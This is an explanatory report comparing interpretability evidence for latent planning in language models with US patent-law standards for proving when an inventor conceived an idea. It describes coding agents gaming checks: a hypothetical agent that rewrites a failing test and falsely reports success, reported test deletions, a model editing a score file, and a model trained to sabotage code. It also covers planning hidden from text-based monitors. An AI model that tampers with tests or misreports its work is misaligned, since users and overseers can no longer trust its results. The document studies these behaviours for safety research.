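# What evidence could show that an AI system formed a plan before acting

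## What does it mean to form a plan before acting?

An AI system forms a plan before acting when it represents a future action or outcome and that representation shapes the steps leading to it. This matters to AI safety because much of the monitoring of AI systems relies on the text they write, and a plan may not appear in that text. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, warn that unwritten planning could let a model scheme without alerting outside monitors. It is also easy to mistake an improvised action for a planned one. Evidence of planning comes from experiments on the inside of neural networks and on behaviour. American patent law has been used for more than a century to decide when inventors first had their ideas, and its standard of proof can be used to judge this evidence.

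### One edited test, three histories

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running programs, to make a failing test pass. The test checks a function that returns the number of days in a month. For February 2024 the function returns 28, but the test correctly expects 29 because 2024 was a leap year. The agent opens the test file, opens the function, runs the tests, and changes the 29 in the test to 28. It then reports that everything passes, although the function still has the bug.

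Three different histories could have produced that changed number, and each would leave the same commands in the log. In the planned run, the agent decides to change the test as soon as it reads the instruction, and it opens the function only to learn which wrong number it returns, because the test will need that number. In the improvised run, the agent chooses one step at a time. It has no edit in mind when it opens the files, and it decides to change the test only after seeing the test fail. In the habitual run, training has rewarded edits to test files so often that a failing test and an open test file are enough to trigger one.

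Real agents sometimes tamper with tests, though those of 2025 rarely did so in this way. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial coding agents hard programming problems in a directory where nothing stopped them from editing the test files. On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, Google's agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, modified a test file 0.7% of the time and deleted one 3.4% of the time. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did neither. Gemini's solution was correct in every case where it deleted the testing script, so it had nothing to hide. Gabor and colleagues attribute the deletions to training that taught the model to clean up its own test files. They inferred this from the pattern without having the training data, but it fits the facts better than a cover-up does.

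Other researchers deliberately tempt agents to cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) alters a test in existing coding tasks so that it contradicts the specification. For example, where the correct answer is 4, the altered test requires 5. An agent that passes must have departed from its instructions. This is a clear way to catch cheating, but it doesn't show when the agent decided to cheat, or whether it made that decision at all before writing the code.

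### Plans, goals, habits and improvisation

In the planned run, unlike the other two, something formed early and kept influencing what the system did. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, built an account of human intention around this kind of persistence. "We are planning creatures," he wrote, and he argued that an intention is a distinct state of mind that can't be reduced to desires and beliefs. In his example, a man wants to play basketball today and also wants to finish a paper today, but knows he can't do both. He can rationally want both, but intending both would be a mistake, because his intentions have to fit together into something he could carry out.

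Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* gives two reasons for deciding in advance. People often lack time to deliberate at the moment of action, and they need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Bratman describes intending to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. This intention is only part of a plan, because he still has to work out how to get to the airport. His choice has to fit with his other plans, so he rules out an afternoon limousine because he is meeting a friend then. He can then choose between a cab and a bus based on cost and speed. The intention helps only if it is fairly stable. He can change it if circumstances change, but by default he does not reconsider it.

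The planned run follows the same pattern. Once the agent has settled on altering the test, its problem is to find out what number the function returns. Its constraint is to leave the function alone, because a repaired function would return 29 and fail the altered test. Stability would show if the agent came across an obvious one-line repair halfway through and still carried on with the edit, as a committed agent would tend to do. An improvising agent might well take the repair.

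This report uses "plan" in a weaker sense than Bratman's "intention". A plan requires only an earlier representation that shapes later steps, so a system that drops it at the first obstacle still had one. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) applies the fuller account to machines, in a design for an artificial agent whose plans limit how much further reasoning it has to do. That agent would have plans because its designers put them there. Nobody gave language models a planning component of that kind, so experiments are needed to find out whether anything inside them plays that role.

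Philosophers also disagree about whether an intention has to be a separate state that precedes the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a view, going back to Elizabeth Anscombe, that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it. The more common view treats intention as a mental state, and the search for a plan inside a network relies on a similar assumption. Even on the common view, a person can act intentionally without planning, as when someone waves an arm. The improvised edit is therefore not an accident, and showing that an agent had no plan would not show that the edit was innocent.

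A goal is looser than a plan. It is an outcome that a system tends to bring about across changing circumstances, whether or not it has worked out how. All three runs are compatible with the goal of getting the test to pass. One way to check for that goal is to make the test file read-only and run the agent again. If the agent has the goal, it should find another route, perhaps by marking the test as skipped. If it has only the habit, it will try the edit, get an error and have no particular reason to try something else. Habits also appear where they serve no purpose, as Gemini's deletions probably did.

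Predictable behavior is poor evidence of a plan. If the agent edits the test in ninety runs out of a hundred, an observer can forecast the next run with some confidence, and equally well whether the cause is a plan or a habit. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Anyone can predict its output ten steps ahead, but the model doesn't need to plan to produce it. The agent's network could even contain its own forecast that sessions like this one usually end in an edited test, without that forecast affecting any of its actions.

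### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a special character) at a time. The network takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. To use a tool, the model writes a command in the same way, and a surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the text.

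The network turns input text into output probabilities through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers these layers compute for a particular input are called activations. The network's weights, by contrast, are set during training and stay fixed while the agent works. Each token has its own activations, and a mechanism called attention lets the computation at later tokens use activations from earlier ones. So what the network computed while processing the programmer's instruction can still affect a token it produces a thousand tokens later.

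Writing token by token does not rule out planning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet. They expected the model to improvise, but in about half the poems they investigated, they found that it represented candidate rhyme words before it began the line.

People can rarely interpret a single activation, so researchers look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that they can match to a concept. They collect the passages in which a candidate feature is most active, see what the passages have in common, and give the feature a label such as "Texas". The labels are human interpretations, and the methods are incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that theirs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

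To use a probe, a researcher first chooses what information to look for. *hacktrace* (2026), a paper on detecting cheating by coding agents, describes probes as simple classifiers that extract information from a model's intermediate representations. For the test-editing agent, a researcher might gather several hundred runs, some ending in an edited test and some in a repaired function. They would record the activations at the moment the agent finishes reading the instruction and train a probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe does well on new runs, the activations at that moment contained information that distinguishes the two groups, though the agent may not have used it.

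To find out whether a network uses what it represents, researchers change its activations during a run and observe the effect. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, it answered Sacramento. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a similar check. Researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it, and before it answered they could read "soccer" in its activations. That pattern might have tracked the answer without affecting it, as a scoreboard tracks a game. When they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", Claude said that it had been thinking of rugby.

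Many current models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text is made of tokens like any other output, and it can differ from the computation behind the answer. Even a short explanation given afterward can differ from that computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude adds 36 and 59 using one pathway that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude instead described the standard method of carrying the one.

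### Before what?

"Before acting" can refer to several moments. The narrowest is just before the next token. When the agent has typed everything in the altered line except the number, its activations will favour 28, just as any language model's activations favour each token it is about to write. Hanna and Ameisen therefore count a representation as planning only if it concerns something further ahead than the next token.

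A second possibility is that the agent settled on the edit before it wrote its reasoning, which researchers call pre-commitment. It might then write a careful paragraph weighing whether the function or the test is at fault, even though the outcome is already fixed. Or the reasoning might influence the choice, with the agent settling on the edit at the end of its reasoning but before its first tool call. At that stage the agent has not opened any file, so it cannot know that the function returns 28. It can have at most a partial plan, such as "change the test so that it passes", with the number to come later. It is hard to say how much detail an early representation must contain before it counts as a plan for this particular edit.

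The habitual run also has a cause that predates the task, namely training, but nothing in the network represented this particular test until the programmer supplied it. A disposition from training can show up early in a run. Anthropic researchers examined a model that colleagues had deliberately trained to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, words such as "secretly" and "fraud" were already readable in its activations at the start of the response. This is good evidence of a disposition left by training, but much weaker evidence that the model had planned any specific piece of sabotage.

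Researchers do not always make clear which "before" they measured. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), for instance, finds that signs of reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting the measure, as the test-editing agent does) often appear in a model's activations earlier than in its final output. That could mean anywhere from one token before the output to the first line of a long chain of thought.

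### What the evidence has to establish

Anyone who claims that the agent planned its edit therefore has to establish whether the supposed state existed, what its content was and when it existed, and whether it caused the action.

During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the score file instead. The researchers used a technique that lists the words a model's current activations make it more likely to say later. "Realistic" appeared over the sentence in which the model decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values. The model evidently had some relevant internal state, but its content is harder to determine, because "manipulation" could reflect either an intention to deceive or mere recognition of what was happening on the page. The readings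 coincide with the decision and the typing, so they do not show that a plan existed earlier. Anthropic's account reports no intervention on those activation patterns, so it does not establish whether they caused the edit.

Patent law is a useful comparison because courts have had to determine from outside evidence when someone had an idea and what the idea was. Under US rules for patent applications filed before March 2013, two people who claimed the same invention could dispute who had thought of it first, and each had a motive to remember an early date. Courts could not inspect anyone's memory, so they had to decide what counts as having the idea (which they call "conception"), how complete the idea must be, and what evidence besides the inventor's word can prove it.

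## How do courts prove that an inventor had an idea by a certain date?

American courts ask whether the inventor had a definite idea of the whole invention by the claimed date, and whether anything besides the inventor's own word shows it. The leading statement of this test is *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), a decision about the AIDS drug AZT by the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country.

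### Who invented AZT as a treatment for AIDS?

In the autumn of 1984 the drug company Burroughs Wellcome began testing compounds that might stop HIV on two mouse viruses from the same family as HIV. AZT, which chemists already knew how to make, worked well against both. On February 4, 1985, the company sent a sample, labelled only "Compound S", to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which could test it against live HIV in human cells. By February 6 the company had prepared a draft patent application for using AZT to treat people with HIV. On February 20 Samuel Broder of the NIH telephoned to say that Compound S was active against the virus.

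Two generic drug makers, Barr and Novopharm, later argued that the NIH scientists were co-inventors. Barr had a license from the government, so it could sell AZT if the government owned a share of the patents through its scientists. The case therefore depended on whether Burroughs Wellcome's five inventors had finished the mental part of inventing before Broder's call.

The court defined conception, the mental part of inventing, as forming "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention." Building the invention and finding that it works is a separate stage called reduction to practice. An inventor can also complete that stage by filing a patent application that adequately describes the invention.

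### What the idea has to contain

The idea must be specific and settled. The Federal Circuit contrasted "a particular solution to the problem at hand" with a general goal or a research plan. Burroughs Wellcome started with the goal of finding a treatment for AIDS, which alone would not have counted as conception. Its inventors moved beyond that goal when they chose AZT and worked out how to give it to patients. In *Smith v. Bousquet*, a 1940 insecticide case, two rivals each claimed to have been first to think of using certain known compounds against insects. Neither had conceived the invention by the early dates they claimed, because neither had in mind which insects the compounds might kill or how to apply them.

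The same terms apply to the coding agent that edits a failing test. Its goal is to make the test pass, and a plan to replace the expected number in the file with whatever the function returns is a particular solution, even before the agent has found the number.

The idea must also be complete enough that a person of ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research or experimentation. The AZT draft easily met this requirement. It gave the compound's structure, explained how to turn it into a medicine, and listed doses and ways of giving the drug that matched those the Food and Drug Administration later approved. Barr and Novopharm conceded that a skilled reader could have followed the draft.

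An inventor does not have to know that the invention will work. Barr and Novopharm wanted to show that tests on mouse viruses were a poor guide to HIV, so the inventors had no good reason to expect success. They argued that in an unpredictable science, an idea without some experimental support is only a hope. The court held that the inventors' confidence was irrelevant, because finding out whether an invention works is part of reduction to practice.

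The inventors' reasons for choosing AZT were irrelevant too, since even a lucky guess can be a conception if it is definite enough. The court relied on *MacMillan v. Moffett* (1970), in which an inventor's reasons for including a particular compound, or lack of reasons, made no difference as long as he "did think in definite terms" of the method he claimed.

The court was stricter about the company's sixth patent, which covered using AZT to raise a patient's count of T-cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. No document recorded that the inventors expected this. The circumstantial evidence was that the draft application described how HIV kills T-cells, and a draft plan for the first trial in patients included instructions for doctors to monitor T-cell counts. In response, Novopharm pointed to suramin, an earlier drug that had some effect on HIV but apparently did not restore T-cells. It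 also argued that the company had written the trial plan with the NIH.

The court sent this question back to the trial court. It held that the inventors must actually have had the idea in mind, and that it was not enough that a skilled person could have thought of it. Judge Alan Lourie disagreed. He reasoned that treating HIV patients with AZT apparently always raises their T-cell counts, so calling these two separate inventions was like saying that giving aspirin for pain is one invention and giving it to trigger the mechanism that relieves pain is another. His objection is fair as to who should own the patent, but the majority's rule is safer for deciding what someone had in mind, because people often fail to foresee the consequences of their ideas.

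### Why a document is only evidence of the idea

Burroughs Wellcome relied on its draft application to prove the date. The Federal Circuit wrote that "conception occurs in the inventors' minds, not on paper," and accepted the draft as evidence corroborating the inventors' claim that they had the idea.

A dated record shows the latest date at which an idea could have arisen, though the idea may be older. The judges admitted that they did not know precisely when the inventors had conceived the treatment, only that they had done so by the time the company prepared the draft. That was enough because the NIH result came two weeks later.

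The majority also considered what happened afterward. It wrote that if later experiments reveal so much uncertainty that the inventor's idea was not really specific, there was no conception at the earlier date. In this case, the NIH test was brief and confirmed what the draft already described, and ordinary clinical trials followed without a long period of research and redesign.

Lourie objected to this as well. He argued that corroboration has to prove that the mental act occurred on a certain date, and that it has to come from somewhere other than the inventor. In his view, a successful experiment meets neither requirement, and a failed one does not erase the idea that led to it. He was right about dates, because a success in October cannot show that the inventor already had the idea in March. Later work is better evidence of what the original idea included. If inventors spend months adding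 parts that their design turns out to need, the original idea probably lacked those parts.

### Whose word counts

A dated document is weak evidence if only the inventor can explain it. In the Federal Circuit case *Apator Miitors ApS v. Kamstrup A/S* (2018), Jens Drachmann had invented an ultrasonic meter, but another application, by Nielsen, had a filing date eighteen days earlier than the one for Drachmann's meter. Under the law that applied, Drachmann's side could overcome the earlier date by proving that he had conceived the meter before it and then worked diligently on the meter. His side offered his sworn declaration, three emails and some drawings.

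In an email of February 15, 2010, Drachmann wrote that he was attaching a sample of his new mechanical design. Nothing in the email showed which file he had attached, or even that there was an attachment. Only his declaration connected the email to the image he later produced. The other two emails mentioned a presentation, but they didn't show which file, if any, was attached either. The drawings carried a modification date of January 30, 2012, nearly two years too late. Drachmann said his file-naming system showed they were older, but there was no other evidence that he had such a system.

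The court called this a "catch-22" because the emails and drawings were supposed to support Drachmann's testimony, but they did so only if a reader already accepted that testimony. A copy of the attachment from a recipient's own mailbox might have supported it independently.

Judges assess corroboration under a "rule of reason", which means that they weigh all the pertinent evidence together and do not require any one kind of document. An inventor's unwitnessed notebook can therefore add to stronger evidence, but it is not enough alone, because corroboration must not depend solely on the inventor. This applies even when everyone believes the inventor. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the tribunal inside the US patent office that first heard the case, ruled against Apator even "accepting as true every statement" in Drachmann's declaration. Kamstrup had not rebutted his account, but it did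 not need to, because Apator had to prove the earlier date.

A second person's testimony can also fail to show what the inventor had in mind. In *Bosies v. Benedict* (1994), an inventor wrote a chemical formula in his notebook that included the letter *n*, but he did not record what *n* stood for. A colleague testified to having understood its meaning. The Federal Circuit found this insufficient because it showed only how the colleague interpreted the formula. A researcher who labels a feature in a neural network is in a similar position to that colleague and needs a further test of whether the label is accurate.

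### Recognizing an invention and knowing that it works

Someone can make an invention without having the idea of it. In *Silvestri v. Grant* (1974), two teams disputed who had first invented a new form of the antibiotic ampicillin that kept better in storage. A predecessor of the Federal Circuit held that the inventors had to recognize at the time that they had a new form, so producing it by accident without noticing that it was new would not count. They did not have to describe it in the words the patent claim later used.

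*Invitrogen v. Clontech* (2005) applied this rule to an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The natural enzyme also destroys the RNA it copies, and Invitrogen held patents on versions without that side effect. Its competitor Clontech argued that researchers at Columbia University had made such a version first. The Federal Circuit held that the researchers must also have understood at the time that their enzyme lacked the side effect, and that a later understanding could not be backdated. In *A "Bare Hope of A Result"* (2025), the law professor Jacob Sherkow describes a line of cases on whether inventors recognized what they had made, which goes back at least eighty years.

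Courts require inventors to have recognized what they invented, but not to have known that it would work. The AZT inventors knew exactly what they had in mind, but not whether it would help anyone. The Columbia researchers were said to have an enzyme that worked, and the dispute was over whether they had realized what it was. By the same standard, a coding agent's uncertainty about whether its altered test will pass would not count against the claim that it planned the alteration.

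### When only the experiment completes the idea

Some inventions can't be conceived without making them. Lawyers call this simultaneous conception and reduction to practice, because the idea is complete only when the experiment succeeds. *Amgen v. Chugai* (1991) concerned the gene for erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. A scientist at a rival company had proposed a strategy for finding the gene before Amgen's scientist isolated it. The Federal Circuit held that this proposal was not a conception of the gene, because conceiving a chemical substance includes knowing its structure, and nobody knew the gene's sequence until someone had isolated it. Others had also tried the strategy and failed.

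In a related case, *Hitzeman v. Rutter* (2001), the inventors hoped that yeast would assemble a hepatitis B protein into particles of a certain size, which nobody had yet got yeast to do. Their patent claim specified those particles, and the court decided that the inventors had only a "bare hope" of getting them.

Barr and Novopharm wanted to apply the *Amgen* rule to every unpredictable science. The Federal Circuit refused, holding that uncertainty matters only when the particular inventor's idea is itself uncertain. AIDS research was highly unpredictable in 1985, but chemists already knew AZT's structure and how to make it, so the idea had no missing part. It can be hard to tell whether an experiment supplies a missing part of an idea or only confirms that the idea was right. Two institutions have been arguing about that distinction for a decade in their dispute over CRISPR.

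### The CRISPR priority dispute

CRISPR-Cas9 is a gene-editing system that biologists adapted from a defense bacteria use against viruses. A protein called Cas9 cuts DNA, and RNA guides it to the right place. In bacteria, the guide consists of two RNA molecules. Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues joined the two into a single guide. Lawyers call their side CVC, after the University of California, the University of Vienna and Charpentier. The Broad Institute, MIT and Harvard are on the other side, and their claim rests on the work of Feng Zhang.

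They are fighting over the use of the single-guide system in eukaryotic cells, the kind that make up plants and animals, so editing DNA in a test tube is not enough. In an earlier round in 2018, the Federal Circuit held that editing in eukaryotic cells was a separate invention, because scientists at the time of the invention could not reasonably have expected the system to work there.

| Date | What happened |
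|---|---|
| March 1, 2012 | CVC's Martin Jinek draws the system in a witnessed notebook, with the label "target DNA in mammalian cell" |
| May 25, 2012 | CVC files its first patent application |
| June 21, 2012 | CVC presents its test-tube results at a conference in Berkeley |
| October 5, 2012 | Broad has a working system in eukaryotic cells |
| October 31, 2012 | CVC has its own working system, by its account |
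| January 28, 2013 | CVC files its first application to describe the eukaryotic system adequately |

Broad's date, October 5, is the day one of its scientists submitted a manuscript to a journal, according to IP Update's *Take That Conception Out of the Oven*. CVC finished the invention later, so to win it had to prove that it conceived it before that date and then worked on it with reasonable diligence. Unlike Drachmann's emails, CVC's notebook page had a witness and a drawing on the page itself. The argument has therefore been about whether the idea in the notebook was complete.

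In 2022 the Board decided that it was not, relying heavily on emails in which CVC's scientists called their results disappointing or wrote that there was a problem. In May 2025 the Federal Circuit set that decision aside, in a ruling that the patent attorney Kevin Noonan (2025) describes in detail. The judges found that the Board had confused conception with reduction to practice by, in effect, requiring the scientists to know that their invention would work. Doubts mattered only if they had led the scientists to substantively change their original idea.

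The court identified three errors by the Board. The Board had refused to consider whether a person of ordinary skill could have made the invention work from what CVC had. It had ignored evidence that other laboratories succeeded. And it had not asked whether CVC's scientists described routine methods at the start and then used those methods in the experiments that worked. Noonan thought the ruling amounted to "almost a mandate" for CVC.

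Sherkow thought the court had made the mistake it criticized. He argues that conception is about what was in the inventor's head, and that other people's success in the laboratory reveals little about that. Their success is good reason to think the inventor had conceived the idea if the inventor expected it to work, but it is ambiguous evidence if the inventor had doubts. He was blunter with Bloomberg Law, as Shapiro reports in *Federal Circuit CRISPR Patent Remand Ignites 'Conception' Debate*: "maybe others invented your invention." Noonan told Shapiro that others' successes were relevant to when CVC's conception was complete.

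Both are partly right, because the test asks both what the inventor had in mind and whether the idea was complete. The notebook is the evidence that Jinek had a particular thought on March 1, which other laboratories' results cannot show. But the law measures completeness by whether skilled people could carry the idea out, so the experience of skilled people who tried is direct evidence of completeness. That evidence is good only if they used what CVC had given them and added nothing important of their own.

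#### The Board's second decision

On March 26, 2026, the Patent Trial and Appeal Board ruled for Broad again. Its *Decision on Priority* (2026) addresses each of the Federal Circuit's three points and concludes that CVC had not shown that it more likely than not conceived the invention before October 5, 2012.

CVC's witnesses testified that after the June conference, getting the system to work in eukaryotic cells required only routine techniques. Luciano Marraffini, who discussed the single guide with Zhang by telephone a few days later, called it "just a matter of trying it." The Board pointed out that he had also said Zhang had the expertise to make it work. It considered a person of ordinary skill to be a practicing research scientist with a PhD, and found that such a person was less capable than the laboratories that succeeded quickly. Such a scientist would have needed instructions,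 and the Federal Circuit had already agreed with the Board that CVC's first two patent applications did not provide them.

CVC also relied on four other laboratories that reported success within months of its announcement. It said that they had simply reused techniques from two older gene-editing methods. The Board checked their publications and did not find the earlier papers cited as the source of their methods. It also noted that two of the laboratories had close ties to Zhang's and that the other two were represented by parties claiming the invention. At least two of the laboratories had added a stretch of RNA to the end of CVC's guide. CVC replied that this was unnecessary because one of the others had succeeded with the unmodified guide. The Board accepted that there might be more than one way to succeed, but it also considered that CVC's own collaborators had tried the system in zebrafish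 and worms in the summer of 2012 and had no success to report.

CVC quoted an 1888 Supreme Court decision on Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent, which held that if one person succeeds in following the inventor's description, it does not matter how many others fail. The Board answered that Bell had described the exact electrical conditions his telephone needed, even though he had not yet made it work. The Board thought CVC's early applications contained nothing so precise.

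The most difficult evidence concerned what CVC's scientists did between March and October. By May 28 they had built a piece of DNA, named pMJ874, that makes cells produce the guide RNA. CVC said its first successful experiment in October used the same piece. It acknowledged only one difference in the DNA for making Cas9, a rewritten sequence that helps cells produce more of the protein, and said it had already considered this change in May.

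The Board found that the scientists had been trying other designs and had not settled on one. On October 11, Jinek suggested that they "explore alternatives to our first-generation RNA design," and Doudna agreed. On October 24, almost three weeks after Broad's date, Doudna wrote to two graduate students that the problem was with the RNA, and proposed preparing other versions of Cas9 in case they worked better. CVC argued that a redesigned guide would still have been a single guide, so the idea had never changed. The Board replied that the claim covers a system that can edit DNA in a eukaryotic cell, so the idea includes anything the system needs for that, even if the claim doesn't mention it.

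The Board also held the length of the work against CVC, reasoning that seven months of diligent effort did not fit with having had a complete system that needed only ordinary skill. This put CVC in an awkward position, because it had to prove diligence to win. Duration by itself is weak evidence, because it doesn't show whether the scientists spent the time changing their idea or finding out whether it worked. AZT took about two years to get from the draft application to approval, and the Federal Circuit held that the inventors had conceived the treatment before any of that work.

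On that question the emails favor Broad, because people who are still considering different guides and different versions of Cas9 do not seem to have a settled design. The history of pMJ874 favors CVC, because if the May design was the one that eventually worked, much of the search through alternatives may only have confirmed that the scientists had been right, and the law did not require them to know that.

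The result depends largely on how the idea is described. The idea of using a single guide RNA and Cas9 to edit DNA in a mammalian cell was on paper in March, but the particular combination of parts and conditions that does this successfully was still unsettled in October. The same choice of description arises with the coding agent that decides to change the test before it knows the number. Anyone claiming that the agent had a plan should specify whether the evidence is meant to show the strategy or the exact edit.

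#### Criticism of the decision

In *The Decision on Priority*, Noonan accuses the Board of ignoring its instructions. In his view, it again relied on CVC's statements about difficulties and overlooked similar complaints from Broad's laboratory, where members of Zhang's group had described failed experiments in human cells before Zhang learned of the single guide. Noonan points out that every laboratory that succeeded used a single guide, and that none had thought of it before CVC disclosed it. He also finds it odd that the Board credited Broad's scientists with more than ordinary skill when they finished only slightly ahead of CVC. He suspects that the Board was applying the *Amgen* rule without admitting it. Under that rule, an idea is complete only once it has succeeded.

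Noonan's best point is that the single guide is commonly used, which counts against treating CVC's contribution as a mere hope. But this doesn't settle the matter, because an essential component may not be the whole invention. On Noonan's reading, the Board's approach would make it very hard for anyone in a difficult field to conceive an invention before making it work, and the Federal Circuit rejected that result in the AZT case.

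CVC also argued that Zhang took the invention from its scientists, which the law calls derivation. Marraffini had seen their paper as a peer reviewer and, according to CVC, gave Zhang the sequence of the single guide two days before publication. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board rejected the claim without having to decide exactly what Zhang had learned. To prove derivation, CVC had to show that it had already conceived the invention when the information reached him, and the Board had just found that it had not.

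Noonan expected CVC to appeal but did not report that it had, and it is unclear whether an appeal is pending. Even a final ruling between these two parties would leave other disputes open. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted in *PTAB Again Rules in Favor of Broad in CRISPR-Cas9 Patent Dispute* (April 2026) that related cases involving the companies ToolGen and Sigma-Aldrich were still on hold.

### Where conception still matters

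Knobbe Martens' *One Battle After Another* describes interferences, the proceedings in which CVC and Broad met, as increasingly rare. Since March 2013, the United States has given priority to the first inventor to file an application, and interferences are not available for applications under this system.

Conception still matters for patents under the old rules, as Drachmann's case showed in 2018, five years after the change. It also still decides who counts as an inventor. The question in the AZT case was whether the NIH scientists had contributed to the idea, though nobody disputed that Burroughs Wellcome had filed first. Sherkow adds that the doctrine is now also used to decide whether people who invent with the help of AI have done enough of the conceiving themselves.

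## Is it enough that a future action can be read from a model's activations?

It is not enough. A probe can show that information about an action was present at a certain moment, just as Burroughs Wellcome's draft patent application showed that the company had the idea of using AZT to treat HIV by a certain date. But a probe can't show what the information was for or whether the model used it.

### How researchers read future text

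Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, gave a model the first sentence of a children's story and asked it to add a sentence introducing a new animal. They saved the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it wrote anything. They then let it write, always taking the most probable token, and noted which animal appeared. After repeating this over many stories, they trained a small neural network on 60% of the examples to predict the animal from the activations. They used another 20% to choose the network's size and which of the model's layers it should read, and tested it on the remaining 20%.

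The probe had to choose among four animals that appeared equally often, and it was right clearly more often than the 25% expected from guessing. Other probes predicted the length of an answer, the number of steps in a math solution, and which option the model would pick after explaining its reasoning. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models were far less accurate than the probe. Dong and colleagues call this "response planning," though they leave open whether the information the probes read influences what the model writes.

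Earlier work had looked only a few tokens ahead. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They tested whether, after "Madison Square Garden is located in," the activations at "in" already revealed "York" as well as the next token, "New." Their best method inserted those activations into an unrelated run of the model, after a prompt trained to draw the information out. It identified the token after next more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only how often one token follows another. However, they tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy also rose from 26% where the model was least confident about its next token to 95% where it was most confident, so the method worked best on text that was easy to continue.

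In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to read whole upcoming paragraphs from the activations of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. They saved the activations at the blank line before each new paragraph and decoded them in two ways. First, they pasted them into a copy of the model with an otherwise empty prompt and let the copy write. Second, they trained a linear map from the activations to a numerical summary of the next paragraph, and separate software turned that summary into text. For comparison, they gave another copy the first few tokens of the real paragraph instead of the activations.

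On a measure of similarity to the real paragraph, the pasted activations scored 0.43 and the linear map 0.55. An empty copy scored 0.20 with no help and 0.50 with five real tokens, while the model scored 0.82 when it rewrote the paragraph with all the earlier text in view. The activations at the blank line therefore helped about as much as five tokens of the paragraph. In a test on another model, Gemma 2 9B, the next topic appeared late, with average similarity to the second paragraph's topic rising from 0.12 just before the break to 0.48 at the break.

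### Why a readable future may not be a plan

Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as the presence of decodable information about text the model has yet to write. Hanna and Ameisen object that this definition would include a model that always outputs the same token, as well as their model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. Anyone can predict the constant model's output without looking at its activations, so a probe cannot beat a blind guess, and balanced categories like the four animals are enough to exclude it. They don't exclude the counting model, because its next numbers vary with the current one. To exclude that model, researchers need to compare the probe with a predictor that sees only the text, which would do just as well.

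Much ordinary writing is predictable in the same way. If a story opens beside a pond, a frog is more likely to appear than a lion, and a probe could learn this association even if the model had not yet selected an animal. A powerful probe can compute an answer that the model has not, just as the skilled person in the T-cell dispute might have thought of something the inventors had not.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the model used the information the animal probe had found. They repeated the experiment with a thousand stories, and on Llama-3 8B, one of the models from the original experiment, their probe scored 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect, close to the original result. They then paired each prompt with one that had led to a different animal, and replaced all the activations at the last token of the first prompt with those from the second. If these activations determined the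 animal, the model should have switched to the second prompt's animal. It did so less than 10% of the time in every model they tested, and in most cases the animal did not change.

This is strong evidence that the probe was not reading a plan at that token. It is weaker evidence that no plan existed, because the researchers did not change the activations at earlier tokens and the model could have drawn on those. The stories give another reason to doubt that there was a plan. One continuation introduced "a small, curious fox," and the words before "fox" would have suited a squirrel just as well. If the model had planned to write "fox," the plan did not visibly affect the words leading up to it.

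Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that readable information about distant tokens is uncommon in ordinary text. When predicting eight tokens ahead, their probes did about as well as a baseline that used only how common each word was. The probes did far better at the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet, although the rhyming word was also about eight tokens away on average. Ma and Rui acknowledge that this could happen without planning, because the line has just ended with the word to be rhymed and the model may have copied information about that word forward. When they intervened on the activations at the line break, they found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on them.

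### Preparing for later tokens

A model can also store information that helps with later tokens without preparing for them. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why a model has information useful for later tokens. In "pre-caching," the network computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it does not help with the next one. In the "breadcrumbs" explanation, the network computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to be useful later.

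Wu and colleagues separated pre-caching from breadcrumbs by changing how models learn. Ordinary training adjusts the computation at each token to reduce the error there and at later tokens that draw on it through attention. They trained "myopic" models by blocking the part of the training signal that comes from later tokens. A myopic model can leave breadcrumbs, but training doesn't reward it for pre-caching, so the difference in error between it and an ordinary model measures how much pre-caching helps.

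In an artificial task, small networks received a series of random numbers. The correct output was sometimes the current number and sometimes a sum of sines calculated from the previous ten. The efficient method is to calculate and store each sine when its number arrives, and probes showed that ordinary networks did this. In one version of the task, ordinary networks had an error of 0.003, while myopic networks had an error of 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

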